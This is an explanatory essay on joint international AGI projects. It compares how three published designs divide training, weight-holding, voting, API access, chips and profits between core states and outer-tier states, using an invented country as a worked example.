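# Access Without Development Rights in Joint AGI Projects

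## What does it mean to separate building a model from using it?

In a joint AGI project, several governments together sponsor and oversee an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, defines it as a system or collection of systems that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. So far such projects exist only as proposals, and several of these sort states into two groups. A small core trains the models and decides how to train and release them. An outer tier takes no part in training and instead gets the right to buy answers from the model, time on the project's chips, a place in safety research, or a share of the profits. *Multinational AGI Consortium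 (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for one secure developer under an international treaty, already assumed that states would join for the economic benefits and the gain in global safety, even without seeing the consortium's internal research.

Two tiers are possible because building an AI model and using one are separate activities, which different people can carry out in different places. Similarly, many countries fly aircraft that they could not manufacture. But unlike an airline, which has the aircraft in its own hangar, a state that uses a model over the internet pays for access to a model it does not possess.

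### From data to answers

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the science, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using example answers to imitate, people's ratings, or problems whose solutions a computer can check. This stage shapes much of the model's behaviour, including what it refuses to do. Finally, the developers add filters, tools and an interface.

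Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run and alter the model without the original data or cluster. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. The owner can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and offer an application programming interface (API). With an API, the user sends a request to the owner's computers, which run the model and send back only the answer. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. An API lets people use the tool without giving them the information to copy.

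Building and using a model also differ in how their costs scale. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of inference grows with the number of users, whereas the cost of training is the same however few people use the model. It projects that the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though it warns that the method behind these figures is weak. A small country can therefore afford to use a model long before it can afford to train one.

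One party can shut another out at almost every stage, starting with chips. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, observes that the few countries that host advanced chips have priority access to them and legal authority over them, while everyone else has to rent. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A state without chips cannot train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) or run one at home, even if it is given the weights.

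A state excluded from a model's training has no say in the choices others make about it, and inherits those choices when it uses the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists training data selection among the decisions that developers cannot revise once the weights are public, and it treats model size and investment in safety training as choices to settle before development starts.

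After a model is trained, control over its use depends on who has the weights. An owner who publishes them permanently loses the ability to exclude anyone, since nobody can recall copies that strangers have downloaded. An owner who keeps the weights and offers access through an API can turn away a user, cap the number of requests, forbid particular uses, monitor for violations, withdraw a single capability, or stop the service. The owner can apply these restrictions to some customers and not others, and can change them later.

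### The rights inside "membership"

Calling a state a "member" of a project, or saying it "has access" to the project's models, leaves most of its rights unspecified. Researchers studying fisheries and forests had the same problem with the word "property". Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, replaced it with four positions, each with more rights than the one before. In a fishery, an authorised user may enter and take fish. A claimant can also help set the rules for fishing, a proprietor can also keep others out, and an owner can also sell the position. Two villages that "share" a fishing ground may therefore have quite different rights to it.

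For an AI project the bundle comes apart into ten rights.

| Right | What the holder can do | Who can stop the holder |
|---|---|---|
| To train | Make a new frontier model, alone or as a working partner | Whoever controls the chips; a treaty that limits training |
| To hold weights | Keep a copy and run it at home, including after a quarrel | Nobody can reliably take back a copy, but chip suppliers can limit its use |
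| To set the model's aims | Vote on what the model should do, refuse and put first | The other voters |
| To decide on release | Vote on when a model goes into use, for whom, and whether its weights become public | The other voters |
| To modify | Train the model further, for instance on a national language or legal code | The owner, if the work runs on the owner's computers |
| To inspect | Test the model, study its inner workings, read records of its training | The owner, who sets how deep the inspection goes |
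| To query | Send requests, use the answers, build services on them | The owner, or a government with authority over the owner |
| To use chips | Run its own computations on an agreed share of machines | The operator of the data centre and the state where it stands |
| To receive income | Collect a share of profits | Whoever declares the profits and decides which states qualify |
| To be protected from loss | Keep any of the rights above when the core would rather end it | A party strong enough to ignore the guarantee |

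In this discussion, development rights are the rights to take part in training a model, hold its weights, and vote on how it is built and released. Output access is the right to use what a project produces, and its most common form is the right to query the model.

In practice, a party can hold the rights in one row without holding those in another. In Forethought's draft treaty, companies may buy equity and draw profits but cannot vote. People can also modify or study a model without having a copy of it. Shevlane describes users who train a model further on the owner's machines, with the owner's approval, and outside researchers who upload a tool for examining the model and get back only the results. A state may have a full copy of the weights and still have no vote on the next model.

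### One country on two days

Calder, an invented country of ten million people, has API access to a joint project's newest model and owns 1% of the project's equity. It has no vote in the project and no copy of the model's weights.

On an ordinary day, Calder is hard to tell apart from a core state. Its hospitals use the model to summarise patient records, and a doctor there may well get the same answer as a doctor in a core capital who asks the same question. Its tax office uses the model to draft replies to letters, and local firms sell software that sends requests to the API. The government can combine the model's answers with its own databases and pass laws on what its hospitals may ask. If the project distributes $20 billion in profit in a year, Calder receives $200 million.

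Suppose that on the same day the core votes to change how the model handles medical advice. Calder learns of the change from an announcement or by noticing that the model's answers are different. It can complain, but others make the decision. Calder can use the model and has a claim on the income, but its 1% does not entitle it to a copy of anything.

Then the core refuses service. Requests from Calder return an error message, and Calder cannot restart the model because it never ran there. The country keeps the answers it saved, the software it wrote around the model and the skills of the people who used it. It can move to another supplier, or run a published model itself if one is good enough and Calder has the chips. Either way, it has to rewrite and retest its services, and the tax office goes back to using clerks in the meantime. Calder may still receive the dividend, perhaps increased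 by sales to its competitors, but it cannot use the money to buy a service that the core refuses to sell. If the core also removes Calder from the list of states that qualify for a share, the income stops too.

Something like the refusal in this hypothetical example has already happened. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the US company Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models. Anthropic had to disable them for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had lifted the controls by 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

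The second day would go differently depending on which right Calder had. If it had a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them, but no vote, it would keep its hospitals running on a model that slowly fell behind. A vote in proportion to its equity, without the weights, would let Calder argue against the cut-off beforehand, but it would lose 99 to 1.

### Why designers keep the rights apart

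The risk of theft is one reason to give states access to a model without giving them its weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. Each state that holds a full copy also gives spies more buildings, networks and administrators to target. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes two ways to give participating states a jointly trained model and does not rank them. The first is a central API, which lowers the risk of theft and misuse, but the states may want the weights themselves, and running the model closer to its users could be faster and more efficient. The second is to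 send the weights to licensed bodies in each country and monitor those bodies, as inspectors monitor power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant.

Designers also worry about slow decisions. The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give countries other than the United States real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the daily running to Washington, which makes the plan easier to agree on and less likely to become bureaucratic. Belfield expects allies in a US-led project to have even less influence. Consensus could lead to deadlock and majority voting could leave the United States outvoted, so Washington would more probably notify or consult its partners and then decide. Partners could threaten to leave, but this would give them little leverage unless they supplied something the project needed, such as money, energy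 or chip-making machines.

Limiting who can build models also makes it easier to slow down. A developer with close rivals loses ground whenever it pauses. Forethought therefore wants the project to hold at least a short-term monopoly, and argues that being able to stop for even a few months at a time, while AI is advancing very fast, could be hugely valuable. If a dozen other states had the weights and the know-how, any of them could continue from where the project stopped. The argument assumes that nobody trains a comparable model in secret.

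These are reasons for a core to want few builders, but outsiders also need a reason to accept being left out, and sharing the benefits is meant to give them one. Clare, Manning and Dennis's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes sharing the resources for development, access to finished systems, and profits. It lists making it seem less harmful to "lose" an AI race as one possible motive for sharing. A state that expects cheap services and a dividend from someone else's project has less to fear from staying out of the race and something to lose if it enters. Forethought's draft treaty also penalizes countries that break the training limit by excluding them from all AI-related trade.

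The incentive works only if the core can take the benefits away, and this power is also the basis of critics' main objection, that the arrangement turns partners into customers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) already used that word in its sketch of a joint project, suggesting API access for "customers and businesses" across the participating nations. Abecassis and colleagues describe the risks to a customer state, though they are writing about countries that buy from the United States or China, not about the outer tier of a joint project. The supplier can copy sensitive data, keep its best capabilities to itself, build its own values into the model, worsen the terms of trade or cut off the service. They add that a private firm that dislikes its supplier can look for another, but a citizen cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on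 a foreign model. Clare and colleagues see the same danger of dependence, and note that leading states may regard that dependence as an advantage.

Defenders have an answer to part of this. Shevlane argues that distributing the technology would not distribute power over it, because people with their own copy of a model could use it as they like but would have no say in what anyone else does with it. Only some form of joint government over access could give them that say. On this view, meeting one outer-tier state's demand for weights would not meet another's demand for a vote, or vice versa. Forethought concedes that its list of founding members is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to have any meaningful international control.

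Critics can also point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, where the partners contributed more than money. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists, but Belfield notes that the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

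## Who would control what under the published designs?

The 2023 proposals for a joint developer described how states would be kept out of training in more detail than what those states would get instead. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes that signatories forbid training runs above 10^24 operations outside the consortium's facility and share the benefits equitably. The plan calls for broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the research, and it has no voting rule or formula for dividing the benefits. The Frontier AI Collaborative, also proposed in 2023, was a public-private partnership that would buy or develop advanced AI and pass it on to countries that private firms serve badly, perhaps in return for stricter domestic regulation.

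Three later designs are specific enough to compare right by right. In "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill models the project on an international satellite organisation. Nine founding states would own most of it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. EU states and their close partners would found it together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Belfield describes a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading Western companies, with the computing clusters in the United States.

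The table shows what each design offers the states with the least say. In Intelsat for AGI, these are non-members that accept a limit on training, a status Forethought calls "good standing". In CERN for AI, they are partial members. Belfield's partnership has no separate outer tier, but the allies are close to one because they supply money, chips, energy and researchers while the US government makes the decisions.

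| Right | Intelsat for AGI: non-member in good standing | CERN for AI: partial member | Allied partnership: participating ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | Up to 10^27 operations; above that with the project's permission | Its own models, without limit; in the project, non-sensitive research | Smaller models; the newest chips go to the project first |
| To hold weights | Only if the project publishes them | Published models; licensed ones left open | None, or a copy with a licensed national body |
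| To set aims and decide on release | Only if its reserved equity carries votes | No vote | Consultation, no vote |
| To modify | Left open | Published models | The licensed body may adapt its copy, under monitoring |
| To inspect | Left open | Through non-sensitive research | Some insight through consultation |
| To query | May buy access to models the project opens | Products that run in the cloud | Through the project or the national body |
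| To use chips | No right to buy frontier chips | Left open | Older chips, after the project has used them |
| To receive income | Part of a reserved 10% of equity | Left open | Subject to negotiation |
| To be protected from loss | Members vote on its standing | Full members set the terms | It can withdraw its contribution |

### Permission to train

Intelsat for AGI sets a limit of 10^27 floating-point operations, the individual sums and multiplications a computer performs during training. Under the draft treaty, a member may exceed the limit only with the project's approval, and only under oversight to verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. A non-member loses its good standing if it tries to exceed the limit without permission. Below the limit, anyone may train anything. Forethought's summary of the same design is stricter and has members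 ban all frontier training outside the project. The summary might therefore rule out a very large model for weather or biology that a member could get approved under the draft treaty.

Most governments would give up nothing at first by making the promise. A run of 10^27 operations, the limit, would need at least 200,000 chips, according to an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The research institute Epoch AI lists the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26, half the limit. Some developers have probably passed the limit since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

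States that promise to stay under the limit give up more over time if it doesn't change. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the limit matched today's largest run and that growth continued, the largest run two years from now would use 25 times the limit. States outside the project could still train better models each year as methods improved, but their models would fall further behind the project's. In a separate study of thresholds, Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either raise a threshold over time or deal with many models above it. Forethought expects the limit to change and leaves that decision to the project.

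Non-members would also lack the right to buy frontier chips, "H100s or better", which the draft treaty lists among the benefits of membership. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, so the restriction covers older chips as well as the latest ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A non-member in good standing would therefore have the right to train models using up to 10^27 operations, but no right to buy frontier chips for that training.

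Belfield's design relies entirely on controlling access to chips and bans nothing. Chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. Private developers could join it, build on its models or train smaller ones of their own. When the partnership moved to the next generation of chips, it could sell or transfer the old ones to licensed bodies in participating countries. A state without enough chips cannot secretly break a training limit, so this is easier to enforce than a promise that depends on inspectors catching violations. But it works only while the partnership's members control the chip supply.

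CERN for AI is not meant to be a monopoly, so a partial member could train any model it could afford, though Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the institution itself would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

Core states may not train anything themselves either. In Forethought's design, the contractor does the training, the project owns the resulting models, and the founders pay, vote and host the data centres. The Dutch or Japanese government, for example, would be a part-owner with influence over the contract. In CERN for AI, in-house teams at a central facility would do the sensitive work, while less sensitive programmes could run at partner institutions across Europe. More member countries would then have some research at home, but not the research that matters most for building a frontier model.

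### Counting the votes

Intelsat for AGI ties votes to equity. The United States receives 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders share 15%. The project reserves 10% for countries in good standing and sells the remaining 23% in stages to non-founding members. Companies can buy some of that 23%, but their shares carry no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, and major decisions need two-thirds.

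With 52%, the United States can pass any ordinary decision alone. It can also block any decision, since the other shareholders together have only 48%. Its ability to pass major decisions depends on who buys the 23%.

If states buy all of the 23%, every share carries a vote, and the United States, with 52%, is almost 15 points short of two-thirds. The other founders' 15% would bring it to 67%, just above the threshold of 66.67%. If even one of them refused, the remaining founders would need votes from outside the founding group. The United States could also reach two-thirds without the other founders, because the states that bought the 23% would bring it to 75%.

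Now suppose companies buy the whole 23%. Those shares drop out of the count, leaving 77 votes. The United States holds 52 of them, or 67.5%, so under the treaty text it can make major decisions alone. But 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78, so if a single state instead bought slightly more than 1% of the equity, it could join all the other voters to block the United States.

The United States might also have this power on the first day. If unsold shares carry no votes, it starts with 52 of 77 points and keeps two-thirds of the vote until other states have bought more than one point. During that period, the project would probably choose its contractor and agree on constraints for the "constitution" that describes how its models should behave.

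Both calculations count the votes of countries in good standing, although the draft is unclear about whether those countries have votes. It ties votes to equity, which they would hold, but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. Without their votes, the American share is larger in both calculations.

| Who buys the 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | Total votes | US share | Share of all nine founders |
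|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| States | No | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

If countries in good standing had no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points, instead of 22, for the United States to reach two-thirds alone.

Forethought's summary adds a second condition that is not in the treaty text. At least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must agree to a major decision, so the United States would need five partners however much equity it had. Any four of the other founders could block a release or a change to the model's constitution, even if they held only 7% or 8% of the equity between them. Under the treaty text alone, those four could not block these decisions in either case where companies buy the 23%.

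The omission may be a slip. MacAskill says the proposal is almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and in *An international project to develop AGI*, the Forethought newsletter edition of the note, he adds that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. He says the voting rule is meant to put meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions, and the summary's version does that far more reliably than the treaty text. A government considering the offer would want the second condition in the treaty before it signed.

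Even the stronger version covers only a list of decisions, which includes the choice of contractor, the constraints on the constitution, the timing of deployment, the release of weights, the transfer of intellectual property to companies, and amendments to the treaty. The list omits the price of API access, permission for training runs above the limit, and the limit itself, all of which matter greatly to outsiders. Read literally, the draft leaves these to a simple majority, which the United States has in every row of the table, so it could lower the limit from 10^27 to 10^26 over the objections of every other shareholder.

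Vote shares can't be calculated for CERN for AI, because Petropoulos and colleagues leave the numbers to the founders. Each full member would send one political representative to a board, with votes weighted partly by investment, and the European Commission might have a tie-breaking seat. Partial members would not vote. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Strategic ones, such as how to expand, could need two supermajorities, one among all full members and one among the founders. The board would appoint and replace the executive director and approve large decisions about scaling up and distributing models, but it would stay out of daily operations. No country would start with a majority, so a Dutch vote would probably count for more in CERN for AI than in Intelsat for AGI.

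Allies would have no votes under Belfield's design, though he thinks Washington would have to keep most of them more or less content. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, which sorted allies into three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received, what subcontracts its firms could bid for and how soon it got the aircraft. In such an arrangement, allies that contribute more get better access, but a larger contribution does not give them control.

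### Using a model and holding a copy

Countries in good standing could buy API access only to models that the project chose to open. The project could train a stronger model, use it internally and never offer it to them. Forethought's table promises them "cheap restricted" access, but the draft treaty only allows them to purchase access and doesn't mention price. These countries could also trade in products that AI had developed, and they would receive commitments that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also receive a promise of a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable, though the draft doesn't define a fair share.

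In CERN for AI, the form of access would change as models became more dangerous. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest starting with open weights, which anyone could download, including firms in partial-member and non-member countries. If a model was too risky to publish, qualified firms could license its weights in return for funding, then build products or offer customised versions to others. If a model posed extreme security concerns, the institution would keep the weights and sell only the model's outputs.

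This sequence would disadvantage a partial member, which could hold copies of the early, least important models but would have to rely on someone else's computers once the models became powerful enough to transform its economy. The full members' board would approve important changes in distribution. Full members would also have access to the models in the upper security tier, while partial members would be limited to the lower one.

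Of the three, only Belfield considers giving non-voting governments a copy of a frontier model, which a licensed national body would hold. That body could train the model further for particular uses and sell API access at home. Its monitors would look for unauthorised copying and for modifications that gave the model dangerous abilities.

The Netherlands could take part in all three designs, with different rights in each. As a founder of Intelsat for AGI, it would have votes and perhaps a fragment of the encrypted weights, which it could not run alone. In CERN for AI, it would be a full member with a vote and access to the most sensitive models. In Belfield's partnership, it might have a complete copy of the model that a Dutch agency could adapt to Dutch law, but no vote on the next model.

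### Who decides who qualifies

To be in good standing, a country must verifiably not have tried to train above the limit without permission, and it must not have carried out cyber attacks "or other aggressive action" against members. Inspectors might be able to check the first condition because the limit is a number, although the wording leaves unclear whether a government would be responsible for a private company on its territory. The second condition requires judgement because the draft does not define aggressive action, and a member might count espionage, an export ban or a border dispute.

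The members decide whether a country is in good standing. This counts as a major decision, so it takes two-thirds of the votes, plus six of the nine founders if the summary's version applies. If companies held the whole 23% and the treaty text applied, the United States could decide alone. It is unclear from the draft whether the two-thirds vote is needed to remove a country's standing or to confirm it. There is no provision for a hearing or an appeal. A country that lost its standing would lose its API access, its share of the profits and the project's commitments about its sovereignty at the same time, and members would cut it off from all AI-related trade.

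A country that wanted a say in these judgements would have to invest, because in Forethought's summary the board of governors consists of countries that have put in more than 1% of the investment. The equity reserved for countries in good standing would presumably not count, since it is a grant. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and in a project of that size a seat would cost more than $10 billion. Calder, the invented country with exactly 1% of a project's equity, would just miss the board. New Zealand, though a founder, would also miss it if the eight smaller founders divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, because its share would be well under 1%.

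In CERN for AI, full members could lose their rights too. Petropoulos and colleagues want clear rules for misconduct, with penalties ranging from temporary suspension of voting rights to restricted access to sensitive technology and, for serious breaches, expulsion. Serious breaches would include passing on technology without authorisation and deliberately obstructing the institution's work. They see the lack of such rules as a weakness of existing international bodies and cite the Russian veto at the United Nations. Partial members would also depend on the board, which would define the terms of membership, but they would have no vote in it.

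The allies in Belfield's design have no status to lose, but their only protection is the threat to leave. He does not settle what a departing ally would have to do with its licensed copy of the model, or whether it would keep receiving older chips.

The rights in Intelsat for AGI also expire. MacAskill's treaty is an interim arrangement that a definitive one would replace within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Countries in good standing would therefore keep to the training limit while they might still have built something of their own, and learn their permanent terms after the project had succeeded. The draft does not give them a place in negotiating those terms.

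## What can a state do at each level of access to a model?

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI models, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. At the closed end, only the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. At the open end, the developer publishes everything, including the training data and code. Debates about release often treat these two as the only choices. The levels between them are staged release, a website that the developer hosts, an API, and weights that users can download. OpenAI used staged release in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the risks as it went. A staged release can also fail, as when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, and the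 weights leaked after 12 days.

Shevlane's 2022 idea of "structured access" concerns the middle of this range, where people use a model at arm's length. The developer has to limit what users do with the model and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

Developers now vary access by user as well as by model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists two similar tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders against cyber attacks. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity companies first and opened it to everyone else on 10 November 2026, according to Moon's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now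 widely available around the world* (2026).

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes making access narrower and more conditional as models become more capable. Anyone could download a modest model for learning, but only vetted organisations could use a frontier model, and its weights would not be available for public download.

To see what each level changes, suppose that 300,000 people in Calder, the fictional country with API access to a joint project's model, speak Selvan, which is also fictional. Calder's health ministry wants a diagnostic assistant for rural clinics. A nurse would type what the patient said in Selvan, and the assistant would suggest further questions and likely diagnoses and indicate whether the patient needs a hospital.

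| What the ministry has | What the owner sees | What the ministry keeps after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A finished application | Whatever staff type in | Saved answers |
| Text queries through an API | Every request and answer | Its own software and test cases |
| Token probabilities | Every request and answer | The same, with the recorded probabilities |
| Fine-tuning on the owner's service | The training examples too | The examples, but not the tuned model |
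| Activations, viewed on the owner's machines | The inputs and the tests | Saved results |
| A sealed copy in Calder | Only what the copy reports back | The model, until its licence or key expires |
| Full weights | Nothing, if Calder runs them itself | The model |
| Weights with data, code and checkpoints | Nothing, if Calder runs them itself | The model and the means to study its training |
| Staff in the training team | The staff's work | What the staff learned |

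### On the owner's machines

With a finished application, the ministry can choose which clinics use it, write instructions for nurses and compare the answers with doctors' opinions. It can't add Selvan if the supplier left it out. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compared the languages listed for leading models in early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 8, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 13 and OpenAI's GPT-4 had 27. Only GPT-4's list included Welsh. A model may still work badly in a listed language, so the ministry would need to test it with native speakers.

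An API lets the ministry's own programmers build the assistant. They can attach a Selvan medical glossary and the national treatment guidelines to each request, connect the assistant to clinic records, and use a second request to check the first answer. This may be enough if the model can already read and write some Selvan. But the owner can still reject the whole project, and medical diagnosis is one of the uses Shevlane imagines a developer screening out.

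The ministry also has to send its patients' symptoms abroad. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days by default, because some attacks only show up as a pattern across many requests. Anthropic's staff normally can't read them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can, for example when an automated system flags the content, and a log they can't alter records each time they look. Even if the ministry removes patients' names, a rare disease in a small village may identify the patient.

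Testing the assistant is hard because the model behind an API can change without notice. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests. A user with unusual needs may see a much higher rate. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, and even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. The ministry's questions about infections and poisons might also trigger biology safeguards far more often than average.

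Token probabilities would help the ministry find the model's weak points. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. An ordinary API returns only the chosen token. If the ministry could see the probabilities, it could ask the model whether a case is urgent and send the patient to a doctor whenever "yes" and "no" were nearly equally likely. It would have to check this rule against real cases first, because a 90% probability of the word "yes" does not mean the patient has a 90% chance of being in danger.

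The ministry could also measure how well the model predicts Selvan text, using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In base 2, a token with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10 bits. Suppose a health leaflet scores a total of 4,000 bits in Calder's main language and 11,000 in Selvan translation. The model predicts Selvan much less well, so some of its wrong diagnoses may come from misinterpreting what the patient said.

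Many users can't get these probabilities. Some commercial APIs return them for only the most likely tokens and others return none, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). According to an error message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models did not support them. The ministry could estimate a probability by asking the same question 100 times, but it would have to pay for 100 answers. Owners have a reason to withhold the probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

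Fine-tuning is the first level at which the ministry can change the model. It might upload 20,000 consultations in Selvan, each with a doctor's corrections, and the owner's computers would adjust a copy of the model to fit them. The assistant could then learn local expressions for pain that no glossary covers. Solaiman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. The tuned assistant might, for example, become fluent in Selvan but stop telling patients with chest pain to go to hospital, so the ministry would need to repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning.

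The tuned model stays on the owner's machines, and the owner can close the service. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. In July it also excluded organisations that hadn't queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A ministry that had spent two years collecting consultations could have found the service closed when it was ready to start. However, Tessl, a software company, noted that business customers could still fine-tune Google's and Anthropic's models through cloud platforms.

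Outsiders who study a model on the owner's machines can look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, these change with every request. The ministry's researchers could enter the same symptoms in Selvan and in the main language and compare the activations. If the two patterns diverged early in the processing, the model was probably misreading the Selvan. If they matched but the diagnosis was wrong, more Selvan text wouldn't help. This work takes specialists whom a small health ministry may not employ, and owners rarely allow it. According to Charnock and colleagues, even the outside experts who test frontier models for dangerous abilities can often only send text queries.

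### A copy in Calder

A sealed copy is a model that runs in the user's country but whose weights the user can't read. Shevlane mentions encrypted weights and licence keys as possible tools. The computer would decrypt the weights only inside a protected part of its hardware, and the software would not run without a valid licence. Patient records could then stay in Calder, and the model would keep working if the international internet connection failed. The ministry might still be unable to fine-tune the model or see its activations, because the seal's designer decides what users can do. In a political dispute, whoever controls the key would decide whether the copy keeps running.

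A ministry can sometimes keep its records at home without having a copy of the model. Anthropic plans to let some organisations store the data it uses for safety monitoring in cloud infrastructure they control, according to its *Covered Models*. The model would stay with Anthropic or its cloud partners. This arrangement might satisfy the ministry if privacy were its only concern, but Anthropic could still refuse service.

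With the full weights and enough chips, the ministry no longer needs the owner's permission to fine-tune the model, read every probability and activation, or remove a safeguard that blocks questions about poisons. It can also keep the same version in use, which matters in medicine because a regulator who approves an assistant in March needs to know that nurses are using the same one in October. The owner learns nothing about the patients and can't switch the assistant off, though it can stop supplying improved versions.

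Solaiman and colleagues calculated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published. At the model's original precision and full input length, it needs 12 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff. A less precise version fits on 8 chips. Adjusting all the weights requires 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 H100s at 80 gigabytes each, which would cost roughly $1 million. Cheaper methods adjust only a small set of added numbers, sometimes with worse results.

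The ministry would probably not save money by running its own copy. Suppose the clinics handle 1,000 consultations a day, each using 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a consultation costs 6.4 cents, and the yearly bill is about $23,000. The 12 chips alone would cost as much as nearly 13 years of API use. At 20,000 consultations a day, the API would cost $467,000 a year, and the chips would be cheaper if they could handle the traffic. For a small language community, the reason to hold the weights is privacy and the ability to continue after a refusal.

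A non-member in good standing under Intelsat for AGI might get neither benefit from published weights, because it would have no right to buy frontier chips to run them on.

### What the weights leave out

Nobody can reconstruct the training process from a model's weights. Solaiman separates the model from the components needed to replicate it, such as the training code, the settings, and the measurements developers collect during the training run. Replication also requires the original data. A state that receives only the weights has a working model but lacks the instructions for making it.

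A state that has a model's weights can still improve that model. Calder could continue training on every Selvan book and radio transcript it could find, and the result might be the best Selvan model in the world, but it would still be a variation on an existing model. A larger network has connections that the old weights don't cover, so developers usually train it from scratch. They have to choose its architecture, assemble a better mixture of data, keep a huge cluster running for months, and recognise early when a run is going wrong. They learn much of this from failed experiments, which leave no readable record in the weights.

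The required hardware is also on a different scale. Belfield calculated in 2024 that training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. A run of that size would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. The investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars. A state that could comfortably afford 12 chips would need about a million times as many.

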